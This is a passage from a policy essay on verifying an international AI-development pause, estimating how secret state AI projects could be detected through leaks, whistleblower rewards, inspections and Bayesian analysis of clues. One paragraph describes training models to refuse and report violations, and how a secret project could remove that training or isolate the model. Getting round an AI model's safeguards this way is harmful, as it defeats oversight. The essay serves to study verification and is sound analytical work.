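The range is so wide because the estimate of *p* is very weak. Grimes deliberately counted too many people, which lowers *p* and so favours the conspirators. For PRISM he used all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 1,000 did, *p* would be thirty times higher, and the chance of a leak among 5,000 people over three years would be 75 percent instead of 6 percent.

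Other errors go in the opposite direction. All three secrets eventually came out, and the calculation can't include secrets that nobody exposed. All three also come from a country with a free press and courts that can protect a whistleblower. An engineer in a closed military town has fewer people to tell and much more to fear. Tuskegee was hardly a secret, since the doctors published results in medical journals. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the PRISM value, so it doesn't independently confirm the number.

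The formula also needs to change if the staff grows, because the simple version holds only for a constant *N*. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) explains that one then has to add up the yearly rate over time. If a project grew steadily from nobody to 5,000 people over three years, the lowest *p* would give about 3 percent instead of 6.

The formula's most important omission is discovery by outsiders, which Grimes excluded. His *p* comes from people who spoke to the public or their superiors, not from people whom a foreign service had spent years cultivating. The chance of recruiting an agent depends on how many insiders the service can reach. Suppose it can approach ten people, each with a 3 percent chance of agreeing and a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach. It would have a 26 percent chance of getting at least one agent, but a 40 percent chance of being reported at least once. These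 numbers are invented, but each additional approach does add to the risk of being reported. A service might therefore spend years choosing whom to approach, and a monitor can't become more certain just by approaching everyone.

### The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat

The American project to build the atomic bomb employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and Harry Truman got his first full briefing after he became president. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper described a secret town in New Mexico and named Robert Oppenheimer as its head, but readers had no way to know what it meant. The project stayed secret, so Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret doesn't always hold.

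Soviet intelligence knew far more than the American public. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail, and a young American physicist, Theodore Hall, supplied some of the same information. Neither knew of the other, so Moscow could compare their accounts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American one. The Americans didn't identify Fuchs until after that test, and the public didn't learn about Hall until the 1990s.

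Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West understood the scale of the programme only after one of them defected in 1989. The Soviet Union had set it up in the early 1970s as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and used it to develop weapons in breach of a treaty it had just signed. As far as anyone has disclosed, no Western service had an agent high up in it. Western governments did have suspicions. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a trip to Paris that October.

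If 30,000 people worked at Biopreparat for 15 years, Grimes's formula with his lowest *p* gives an 82 percent chance of exposure, and even odds after six years. Applying his method to Biopreparat itself gives a *p* of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the value he treated as the best case for conspirators. Many of the staff probably believed they were working on vaccines or defence, so *p* for those who knew the truth would be higher. The case is still a reason not to assume that a large secret project must leak within a few years.

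The number of people involved doesn't explain why the Manhattan Project had spies in it and Biopreparat apparently didn't. The Soviet Union had sympathisers among Western scientists, and the Manhattan Project had recruited quickly from several countries during a war. The KGB, the Soviet security service, watched Biopreparat's staff, and few of them could travel. A secret AI project in a closed state would be more like Biopreparat if it recruited only people who had never worked abroad. If it wanted the best researchers, many of them would have foreign friends and former colleagues, and stopping their travel would be a sign that the project existed.

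Researchers might also have an unusual reason to talk. If they came to believe that the project could kill everyone, they might expose it to protect their own families. But a project would try to select people who didn't believe that, and people who did might refuse to join.

Foreign spying is probably more common than either case suggests. An intelligence service that has an agent in a secret programme keeps quiet about it, so historians mostly know of agents who were caught, defected or appear in archives that have since opened.

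### Rewards, interviews and resident auditors

Governments could make it easier for insiders to come forward. Wasil and colleagues suggest secure channels for anonymous reports, rewards for information that proves correct, legal help, job protection and agreements that protect whistleblowers across borders. They cite the precedent of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. In one case, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

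A government that runs a secret project won't pay a fine, so the other parties would have to fund the reward. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 40,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. A reward of $100 million would be 8 percent of that, which is cheap for governments that feared the AI those chips could train. Money alone wouldn't persuade many people whose parents or children could face punishment, so the parties would also have to offer to get the family out and give them somewhere safe to live.

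Large rewards also attract made-up reports. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted he had lied. Monitors should pay only for details they can check, such as a location, a serial number or a supplier's name.

A government could block its citizens from using an online reporting channel, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person conversations between monitors and staff. If monitors meet every employee on a schedule, a meeting doesn't mark anyone as an informer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that employees could confidentially see some of what their employer has declared. A technician who learns that the company has declared 20,000 chips in a building where he maintains 30,000 can report the discrepancy without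 revealing anything else about the work.

Interviews can catch people who never meant to reveal anything. Suppose 25 of a country's 500 leading researchers work on a secret project, and monitors have a 10 percent chance of detecting each one's lies. If they interview all 500, they have a 93 percent chance of catching at least one liar. This assumes that the chances are independent, which coaching would undermine because all 25 would have rehearsed the same story. Monitors could still ask honest researchers about former colleagues. If several remember a team of twenty leaving together for an unfamiliar firm, monitors would have a lead to investigate.

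The MIRI draft would also place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. For example, if OpenAI stopped training new models and only built products from old ones, the United States and China could each put a few auditors inside to check that it complied. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. AI auditors would be harder to train, because they would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary product work, and MIRI hasn't yet defined the difference precisely. They also couldn't see an undeclared site. But they would know the staff, and they would probably notice when the best engineers left or when a team spent its time on work that never appeared in a product.

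These methods also make technical checks harder to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks because it needs several layers of approval. A government that wanted to build a hidden function into its chips would therefore have to keep those people quiet too. The paper regards whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. That seems right. States could start both on the first day of a pause, long before anybody had built better monitoring devices, but they shouldn't treat silence from the staff as proof of compliance.

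### The hope for lie detectors

With a reliable lie detector, monitors could ask a minister or the head of a security service whether a secret project existed, and wouldn't need to find a disloyal employee. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up the development of "silver bullet" technologies, and its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists lie detectors among them. In the AI 2040 scenario, lie detectors are one of the main reasons governments are very confident by 2040 that nobody is running a secret project.

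Nothing available today justifies that confidence. A 2008 report by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, examined whether instruments could identify people with malicious intent at a distance from their bodies or involuntary behaviour (Aftergood 2021). It found that the technology was far from able to do this, and that cultural differences made the problem harder. The report is old, and reading strangers from a distance is harder than questioning a cooperative person in a quiet room. But the point about culture would still apply to American inspectors questioning Chinese officials, or the other way round.

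Even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if few of the people tested were lying. Suppose monitors test 5,000 researchers, 50 of whom secretly work on a banned project and lie about it, and the test flags 90 percent of liars and 10 percent of honest people. It would flag 45 liars and 495 honest researchers, so only one flagged person in twelve would be lying. If the false alarm rate were 0.1 percent, there would be only about five false alarms, and monitors could investigate everyone flagged.

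Testing the people in charge would avoid much of this problem. If a country has 50 officials senior enough that at least one would have to know about a secret project, a test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would have only about a 40 percent chance of wrongly flagging anyone if all 50 were honest. However, a government could hide the project from most of its leaders, choose officials who had trained to beat the test, or refuse to take part. Refusing would look suspicious if other leaders had agreed to the test, but some governments would object anyway to foreigners questioning their leaders about state secrets.

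The two groups that have written most directly about this disagree on whether anyone should build a working lie detector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't recommend it, because a government could use the same device to find dissidents or whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project accepts that there are downsides but thinks faster development would be good on balance if it happened openly, so that no single government or company could capture the technology. Openness would prevent a monopoly, but a dictator could still test his own officials every week. A secret project could also screen its staff for disloyalty, which would make it much harder to penetrate.

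Reliable lie detection may also come too late to protect the first years of a pause. In the scenario, states hide their chips before a deal in 2029, but reliable lie detection arrives only in the late 2030s, with help from advanced AI. It could still uncover an old secret project then. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, it might never arrive, because the agreement would stop much of the AI progress that is supposed to produce it.

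### When AI replaces the staff

All these methods work less well if a project needs fewer people. Suppose AI systems allow 50 researchers to do the work of 500. With the lowest *p*, Grimes's formula would give a 0.06 percent chance that one of them exposed the secret within three years, down from 0.6 percent. A foreign service would have a tenth as many people to approach, and the project could choose each one more carefully. It wouldn't need to recruit hundreds of known researchers, so monitors wouldn't see the pattern of silence that Flerov noticed.

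Some people would remain in the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that humans may still lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres, and oversee the AI systems. Builders and suppliers make up most of the 1,000 to 5,000 people estimated above, and AI that writes code doesn't replace workers such as electricians. But these workers know the least about the project's purpose, so monitors would increasingly have to put together small facts from people who don't realise they are part of anything forbidden.

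*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of "AI whistleblowers". States could require developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. A secret project could remove that training from a model it controls, or start from an older model that never had it. It could also keep the model on a network with no outside connection. But anyone who removed the training would know what the project was trying to hide.

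## Testing a suspicion and inspecting the site

Monitors would combine satellite images, electricity records and reports from insiders to list suspicious sites, most of them innocent. They could inspect only a few, and each request would reveal something about how they had become suspicious, so they would have to judge the strength of their evidence before requesting an inspection.

### Adding up weak clues

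The standard way to update a probability on new evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times L_1 \times L_2$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability before the clues and *p* is the probability after them. Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing a clue at a hidden data centre divided by the chance of seeing it at an innocent site. Suppose analysts have 30 sites they can't explain, and think there is a 30 percent chance that one of them is a hidden data centre. Each site then starts with a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99.

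| What analysts know about one site | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the shortlist | 1 to 99 | 1 percent |
| One clue, 5 times likelier at a hidden data centre | 5 to 99 | 5 percent |
| A second, independent clue, 10 times likelier | 50 to 99 | 34 percent |
| The same two clues, but with a shared cause | 7.5 to 99 | 7 percent |
| Two independent clues and a credible insider (20 times likelier) | 1,000 to 99 | 91 percent |
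| Two independent clues, but no heat in thermal images (a tenth as likely) | 5 to 99 | 5 percent |

Analysts are most likely to go wrong on the fourth row. Suppose the first clue is a large, steady electricity load and the second is rows of cooling units. A cryptocurrency mine has both, for the same reason. Cooling units may be 10 times as common at hidden data centres as at innocent buildings in general, but only 1.5 times as common as at innocent buildings that already have a steady load. Once analysts know about the load, they should multiply by 1.5. Likewise, reports from two intelligence services count as one clue if both rely on the same defector.

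The starting probability matters as much as the clues. An analyst who thought there was only a 3 percent chance that the list included a hidden site would start each site at 0.1 percent, and the two independent clues would raise a site's probability to 5 percent instead of 34. Two governments could therefore look at the same images, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to inspect.

### Why inspectors need leads

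If one of 500 candidate sites is illicit and inspectors visit 50 at random, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it. The MIRI draft would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which would cut the chance to 4 percent. Even if a project had 100 sites hidden among 10,000 similar buildings, inspectors making 20 random visits would have only an 18 percent chance of finding one. Random checks work much better on a chip register, because if 1,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to discover only one of them.

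With a shortlist of 30 sites that includes the illicit one, the same 20 visits would have a 67 percent chance of including it. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, they look for secret plants by combining voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information, and then investigate the suspect site. But the agencies may hold back their best evidence to protect a source, so inspectors would often have to act on a weaker case than the one that convinced the agency.

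### From request to report

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects a site can start by asking the other side to explain it. The other side must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Asking first makes sense for a tunnel or a half-finished building, but it would give the operators of a small cluster time to move it. A cluster of 1,000 H100s fits into 125 servers, which a crew could load onto lorries overnight. A government that suspects a small cluster would do better to skip the question and request a challenge inspection, as the draft allows.

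If the executive council approves the request, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. Emptying a large data centre in that time would be very difficult. The 5,000 servers in a cluster of 40,000 H100s weigh about 650 tonnes, at roughly 130 kg each. But the United States and China would both sit on the council, so either would learn of a request to inspect its own site before the 24 hours began. The requesting government should therefore have satellites watching the site before it files the request.

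Both the host and the requesting country have to approve the inspectors. The draft's technical body would keep lists of inspectors approved in advance, so that a host can't delay an inspection by objecting to names.

Inside, the inspectors mainly need to find out whether the building holds more than 16 H100e that aren't on the register. They can count the chips and check their identities against the register. They should also examine the equipment the chips would need, in case somebody has removed the chips themselves. Forty thousand H100e need at least 52 MW, so transformers, switchgear and pumps sized for that load would be suspicious in a supposed furniture warehouse. Dense fibre cabling between rows of racks would suggest a cluster built to train one model, because computers that do separate jobs need much less of it.

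Records can show what happened before the visit. A hall that drew 60 MW for 90 days used about 130,000 megawatt-hours, and an owner who claimed it had always been empty would have to explain the electricity bill. Inspectors can also compare delivery notes, repair tickets and staff rosters with one another. Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces for particles of uranium that cleaners miss, but computing leaves no such residue, so AI inspectors would depend more on paperwork and fixed equipment.

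The host may have legitimate secrets in the same building. The usual solution is managed access, in which the host can cover equipment, switch off screens and restrict some rooms if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. For example, a host with 200 closed cabinets could let the inspectors choose 30 to open. If 20 of the 200 contained undeclared chips, the inspectors would have about a 97 percent chance of opening at least one of those 20.

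The MIRI draft requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it forbids the technical body to withhold from the United States or China anything it receives. Whatever the inspectors wrote down could reach a rival country's intelligence services, so they would have to make sure their notes contained no unrelated details before they left the site.

The final report should allow for three conclusions: a violation, an innocent explanation, or not enough evidence to tell. An empty hall with 60 MW of new power equipment would fall in the third category, and the inspectors should return.

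### Three sets of inspection rights

Many states have signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access than its basic agreements. The agency can visit declared sites at short notice and take environmental samples elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper by letting any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The MIRI draft changes who can stop such an inspection.

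| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | IAEA | Any member state | Any party, or the council itself |
| Who can stop it | No vote, but for undeclared places a state can offer other means of resolving the question | Three quarters of the executive council, within 12 hours | Any one member of the executive council |
| Notice | 24 hours, or 2 hours for another building at a site inspectors are already visiting | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country, then up to 108 hours before it gets inside | 24 hours after the council's decision |
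| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 in each country |

The convention's voting rule is much better for a monitor than the MIRI rule, which gives the two most likely suspects a veto. Under the convention, a suspected state can't block an inspection alone and would have to persuade most of the council that the request was abusive. A government may give up a veto in negotiations, since the Soviet Union demanded what amounted to one over inspections in the nuclear test-ban talks of the late 1950s and eventually dropped the demand.

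Yet nobody has used the stronger rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. Members have instead asked for special missions, in Syria and elsewhere. Governments probably fear having to reveal a source, finding nothing and facing a retaliatory request.

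Neglect also causes practical problems. Of the 193 members, 49 had not arranged the long-term visas that the convention requires for inspectors, 51 had not said where a team could enter the country, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. A 24-hour deadline under a pause would not help if inspectors first had to spend a week applying for visas.

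The parties to a pause could make inspection requests routine by expecting each side to make several a year, including some for sites it thinks are probably innocent. Each side would get practice. A request would also no longer be a public accusation, so a government with something to hide would find it harder to call an inspection an insult.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and new reactors. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni) that might be a secret nuclear plant. Crews had dug out so much soil that some analysts thought the site could hold a reactor, a reprocessing plant or both, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Nearby dams and a pipeline looked like parts of a cooling system.

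Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, was not convinced. He argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that people in US intelligence had leaked the story to influence policy. He had seen on his visits that North Korea put all sorts of things underground, and he wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

Getting a visit took months. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that American envoys spent 12 hours in talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 and left without acceptable terms. In December, North Korean officials said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. They later dropped the demand for cash and agreed to a visit in March 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States offered a pilot project to grow potatoes and insisted that its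 large food shipments were purely humanitarian. NTI instead describes the food as given in exchange for access, and reports that it totaled 600,000 tons worth about $300 million, the amount North Korea had asked for.

A team of 14 Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May and found a large complex of unfinished tunnels, according to the official report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote in its summary that the excavation was almost complete, but most of the tunnels were still bare rock. The U.S. Department of State said it had no basis to conclude that North Korea had broken the 1994 agreement. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty, according to the Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

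The soil, dams and pipeline the analysts found were real, but they were evidence of some kind of big underground project, and North Korea had many of those. A likelihood ratio has to compare the suspected use with everything else a country puts in its tunnels. The same goes for military bases, which can have large power plants and underground halls for lawful reasons.

The inspection corrected the mistake about what was at the site, but it couldn't establish what North Korea had planned. The U.S. Department of State pointed out that construction was not far enough along for nuclear equipment to be expected. North Korea also had nine months to change its plans between the newspaper reports and the visit. Fordow had no centrifuges either when inspectors arrived, but it did have pipes and electrical cabinets, so inspectors who arrive early should examine the fittings closely.

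Paying for access also sets a bad precedent. If a poor government receives $300 million worth of food for letting inspectors into a suspicious tunnel, it has a reason to dig another. Under a pause, states should have to grant access as a condition of membership, without being paid for each site.

### Three inspections or seven

A government may object to inspectors even when it has nothing illicit to hide. From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year when the United States wanted 20. The Soviets withdrew the offer in late 1961. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced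 their demand to seven, and the Soviets were again suggesting two or three.

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that 20 inspections would have sampled about 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory each year, which implies about 100 events. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, they would have had a 7 percent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with seven inspections, and a 3 percent chance with three, so either quota was useful only with good leads on which events to inspect.

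President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, but the Soviets didn't change their offer, and the two sides hadn't agreed on how an inspection would work. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where verifying a ban would have required inspectors.

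According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to suspect a second purpose, because the Eisenhower administration had seen inspections as a way to open up Soviet society.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this dispute to argue that monitoring AI could undermine itself. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a hypothetical US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs, which is weaker than a pause. To check a run, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, connections and workloads, but the answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computers and which sites its security services used. Fearing this, each side would restrict access, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement would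 use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets. Better analysis wouldn't necessarily help, since AI that detects a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless data, including data a rival stored years earlier.

Daley recommends "filterability", which means that monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. He admits nobody has shown that filtering would work against a hostile state.

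Cryptography could provide part of the filter. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one side run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to the other without revealing the data. These methods would suit declared data centres, where the owner can show that a chip did only permitted work, but they would not help with an undeclared site, because the owner can run the code only on computers it admits to having.

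An inspection of an undeclared site needs less information, because inspectors only have to find out whether a large cluster is there. They can do that without reading the code or learning who uses it. Daley's loop looks much more serious for continuous monitoring of declared chips than for a one-day visit to a warehouse. It would still be a problem at military bases, where even the location and power supply of a computer room may be secret.

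In the test-ban debate, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted that some Soviet cheating might escape notice but argued that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty. Leaders who fear superintelligence could make the same comparison and accept inspections that expose some secrets. But this works only if they agree on the danger. A government that expects to win the AI race and control the result would probably prefer to keep its secrets.

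### What a refusal proves

Suppose a state with a hidden data centre would refuse an inspection nine times in ten, and an innocent state three times in ten. A refusal is then three times as likely from a guilty state, and would raise the probability that the site hides a data centre from 34 percent to 60 percent. At a missile base, an innocent state might refuse eight times in ten, so the same refusal would raise the probability only to 36 percent.

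North Korea provides an example of each kind. In 1993 it refused an IAEA special inspection of two sites at its main nuclear centre and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Laboratory samples had already contradicted its account of its plutonium, so the refusal added to evidence that was already strong. Five years later it resisted a visit to Kumchang-ri, where the tunnels turned out to be empty.

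Monitors can learn more from the alternatives a state offers than from its refusal of an inspection. A government that is hiding a missile programme, but no AI training, might let inspectors measure the building's power supply from outside, visit later with some rooms closed, or send inspectors from a country it trusts. If a state rejects every alternative, including those that would reveal nothing about missiles, its refusal is much stronger evidence of secret training. Monitors should treat a vote in the council to block an inspection the same way.

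### After a finding

If the council under the MIRI draft finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues describe them as a last resort. Except in an emergency, they would follow trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks must publicly explain its purpose, name its targets and say what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

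Daley suggests milder steps, such as more inspections or suspending access to the other side's markets. These would suit a violation that could be a mistake, such as a company's failure to register 200 chips. For a real secret project, the obvious first demand is to switch off the chips, keep inspectors on the site and preserve the records, which would help monitors look for other sites.

Force is where a false alarm does the most damage. Let *M* be the harm from attacking an innocent site and *H* the harm that an attack on a guilty one would prevent. An attack does more good than harm, on average, only if the probability of guilt is above:

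$$p^{*} = \frac{M}{M + H}$$

If *M* and *H* are equal, *p\** is 50 percent, and two independent clues that bring a site to 34 percent aren't enough. If missing a real project is 10 times worse, the threshold falls to 9 percent. If somebody thinks it is a thousand times worse, because the project could kill everyone, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and they could justify bombing all 30 sites on the analysts' shortlist, at least 29 of which are innocent. The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of *M*, which has to include the risk of nuclear war if the target is in a nuclear power. The formula also leaves out the option of inspecting first, which is almost always better when there is time.

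Governments have attacked on disputed evidence before. In August 1998, the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with missiles, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. It has never published proof that the factory made chemical weapons. After a chemical attack in Syria in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed three sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) calls the choice of one site questionable and argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead.

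Sabotage carries less risk of war than bombing, but it is less certain to work. The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran kept enriching uranium. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow. Neither example is much of a guide to a confrontation between the United States and China. Neither country would be likely to keep a promise not to retaliate if the other bombed a suspected data centre on its soil, particularly if the building turned out to be a cold store. Their credible responses to each other are probably sanctions, sabotage and the threat to restart their own AI projects, though restarting would end the pause.

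## Judging whether detection would come in time

Inspections, sanctions and sabotage all take time to arrange, so monitors have to find a secret project well before it could produce a dangerous system. The warning time is the interval between when monitors find the project and when it could produce such a system. It depends on how long each stage of the project lasts and how likely monitors are to notice the project during that stage.

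### One timeline for the whole project

A secret project has to get chips, prepare a site and train a model. If the first model isn't dangerous enough, the project also has to develop it further. The chance that nobody notices any of this is:

$$P_{\text{hidden}} = \prod_i (1 - p_i)^{t_i}$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the yearly chance that monitors find the project during stage *i*, *t*<sub>i</sub> is the length of that stage in years, and Π means multiplying the terms for all stages.

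Suppose monitors have a 30 percent chance per year of finding a project while it buys chips and builds, and a 20 percent chance per year while its chips run. Nobody has measured these chances, so the results are illustrative. If a project takes two years to build and one year to train its model, its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.7² × 0.8, or 39 percent, so monitors have a 61 percent chance of finding it before training ends. If the project already has hidden chips and needs only six months to convert a building before the same year of training, that chance falls to 33 percent.

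The last column of the table counts only discoveries that leave governments at least six months to act. Six months is a short time, since the Americans took nine months to get into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri.

| Project | Building | Running | Found before it finishes | Found at least six months before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from a secret fab with imported tools | 4 years | 1 year | 81 percent | 79 percent |
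| Chips diverted after the agreement | 2 years | 1 year | 61 percent | 56 percent |
| 40,000 H100e hidden before the agreement | 6 months | 1 year | 33 percent | 25 percent |
| The same, with a site already prepared | None | 1 year | 20 percent | 11 percent |
| 500,000 H100e hidden before the agreement | 6 months | 1 month | 18 percent | 3 percent |
| 40,000 H100e hidden before the agreement, with 5 years of further development | 6 months | 6 years | 78 percent | 75 percent |

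Chips hidden before the agreement are the hardest case because the project doesn't need the purchases and deliveries that monitors are best placed to notice. Neither fab inspections nor a register of new sales would reveal them. A large hoard is even harder to catch in time because it also shortens the training run. The 500,000 H100e in the fifth row would draw about 650 MW if they were H100s, so monitors should have a better chance of spotting them than the table assumes. But the whole project lasts only seven months, so monitors would need a 50 percent yearly chance of detecting it to match the 33 percent chance of detecting the smaller hoard's project before it ends.

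Hoards of this size are plausible. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought more chips than that into China by the end of 2025. The diversions Epoch AI could document equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. If governments started a chip register a year before the agreement, monitors would have an extra year to notice someone hoarding. If they had a 30 percent chance of noticing during that year, their overall chance of finding the project in the third row would rise from 33 to 53 percent.

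The model also shows how good monitors need to be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90 percent as an example of the confidence that a monitor might accept. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a project that lasts 18 months, monitors would need a 78 percent chance of finding it each year, which even good monitoring may not achieve. They would need a yearly chance of 54 percent for a three-year project and only 21 percent for a ten-year project, so mediocre monitoring is enough for a project that slow.

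However, the formula overstates the chance of detecting long projects because it assumes that chance stays the same every year. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, with a 50 percent yearly chance of discovery, and half are careful, with a 10 percent chance. If every project had the average yearly chance of 30 percent, 83 percent would be discovered within five years, but for this mixture the figure is 69 percent. After five years, 95 percent of the projects still hidden would be careful ones, so monitors would learn much less from another year without a discovery than they did from the first.

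### The AI Futures Project's odds

Whether detection comes in time depends heavily on how long the last stage takes. The project with 40,000 hidden H100e has a two-in-three chance of finishing unnoticed if one training run is enough, but about a one-in-five chance if it needs five more years of development. The AI Futures Project is relatively optimistic largely because it believes a secret project would need many years.

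In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter speaking for the team estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would reach top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) undetected before 2040. TED-AI is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all mental work. The commenter gave three reasons why this would be difficult. The project would struggle to stay hidden. It would also struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, because monitors would check what those AIs were doing. Even if it had diverted chips very competently, it would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal.

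The 10 percent combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of succeeding. If every secret project needed all 11 years from 2029 to 2040, and only detection could stop it, a 10 percent chance of success would imply a 19 percent chance of detection each year. If half the projects would fail even if undetected, the implied chance would be 14 percent. The yearly chance of detection would be higher if some projects could finish in a few years.

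The factor of 30 matters as much as detection. By the rough rule that research speed is proportional to compute raised to an exponent α, a project with a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute would make the following progress in those 11 years:

| α | Equivalent progress at a leading lab |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 4 months |
| 0.5 | 2 years |
| 0.3 | 4 years |

In the scenario, the leading labs are only about a year from an intelligence explosion when the deal begins. The team's odds therefore make sense if α is high. If α is 0.5 or lower, a secret project would have enough time, and the monitors would have to find it.

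A reader asked about another possible shortcut, in which the secret team discovers a brain-like design that needs far less compute. The reply was that such jumps have been rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, though advances in neuroscience might make finding one easier. This record is a fair reason to give the idea a low probability, but ten years of help from expert-level AI could produce those advances.

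In the branch of AI 2040 where China cheats, it hides its 500,000 H100e under a hydroelectric dam, and the project probably fails. The team thinks monitors would very likely detect a project of this size even without the lie detectors that the scenario expects by 2040, but it is less sure about that case. Many team members had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial, so the 10 percent is best read as the centre of a wide range.

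The commenter put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by 2040 at about 50 percent. Astral Codex Ten also ranks hidden compute as a smaller risk than the deal collapsing. The two risks are connected, because governments that can't rule out a secret project have a good reason to leave the deal.

### Whether six layers are really six

MIRI is more confident about distributed training, saying that its combined methods make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep an illicit distributed operation secret. It gives no probability, and its broader optimism about verification relies partly on leaders being willing to threaten force. MIRI expects at most 500,000 H100e to escape monitoring. If a project had all of them in one place and could finish in seven months, monitors would need a 98 percent chance of detecting it per year to be 90 percent sure of finding it before it finished.

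Confidence in a combination of methods depends on whether they fail independently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification that it calls "largely independent", and says that each could verify compliance alone if fully implemented. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But the layers differ in what they can do about undeclared chips.

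| Layer | How it works | Use against chips hidden before the agreement |
|---|---|---|
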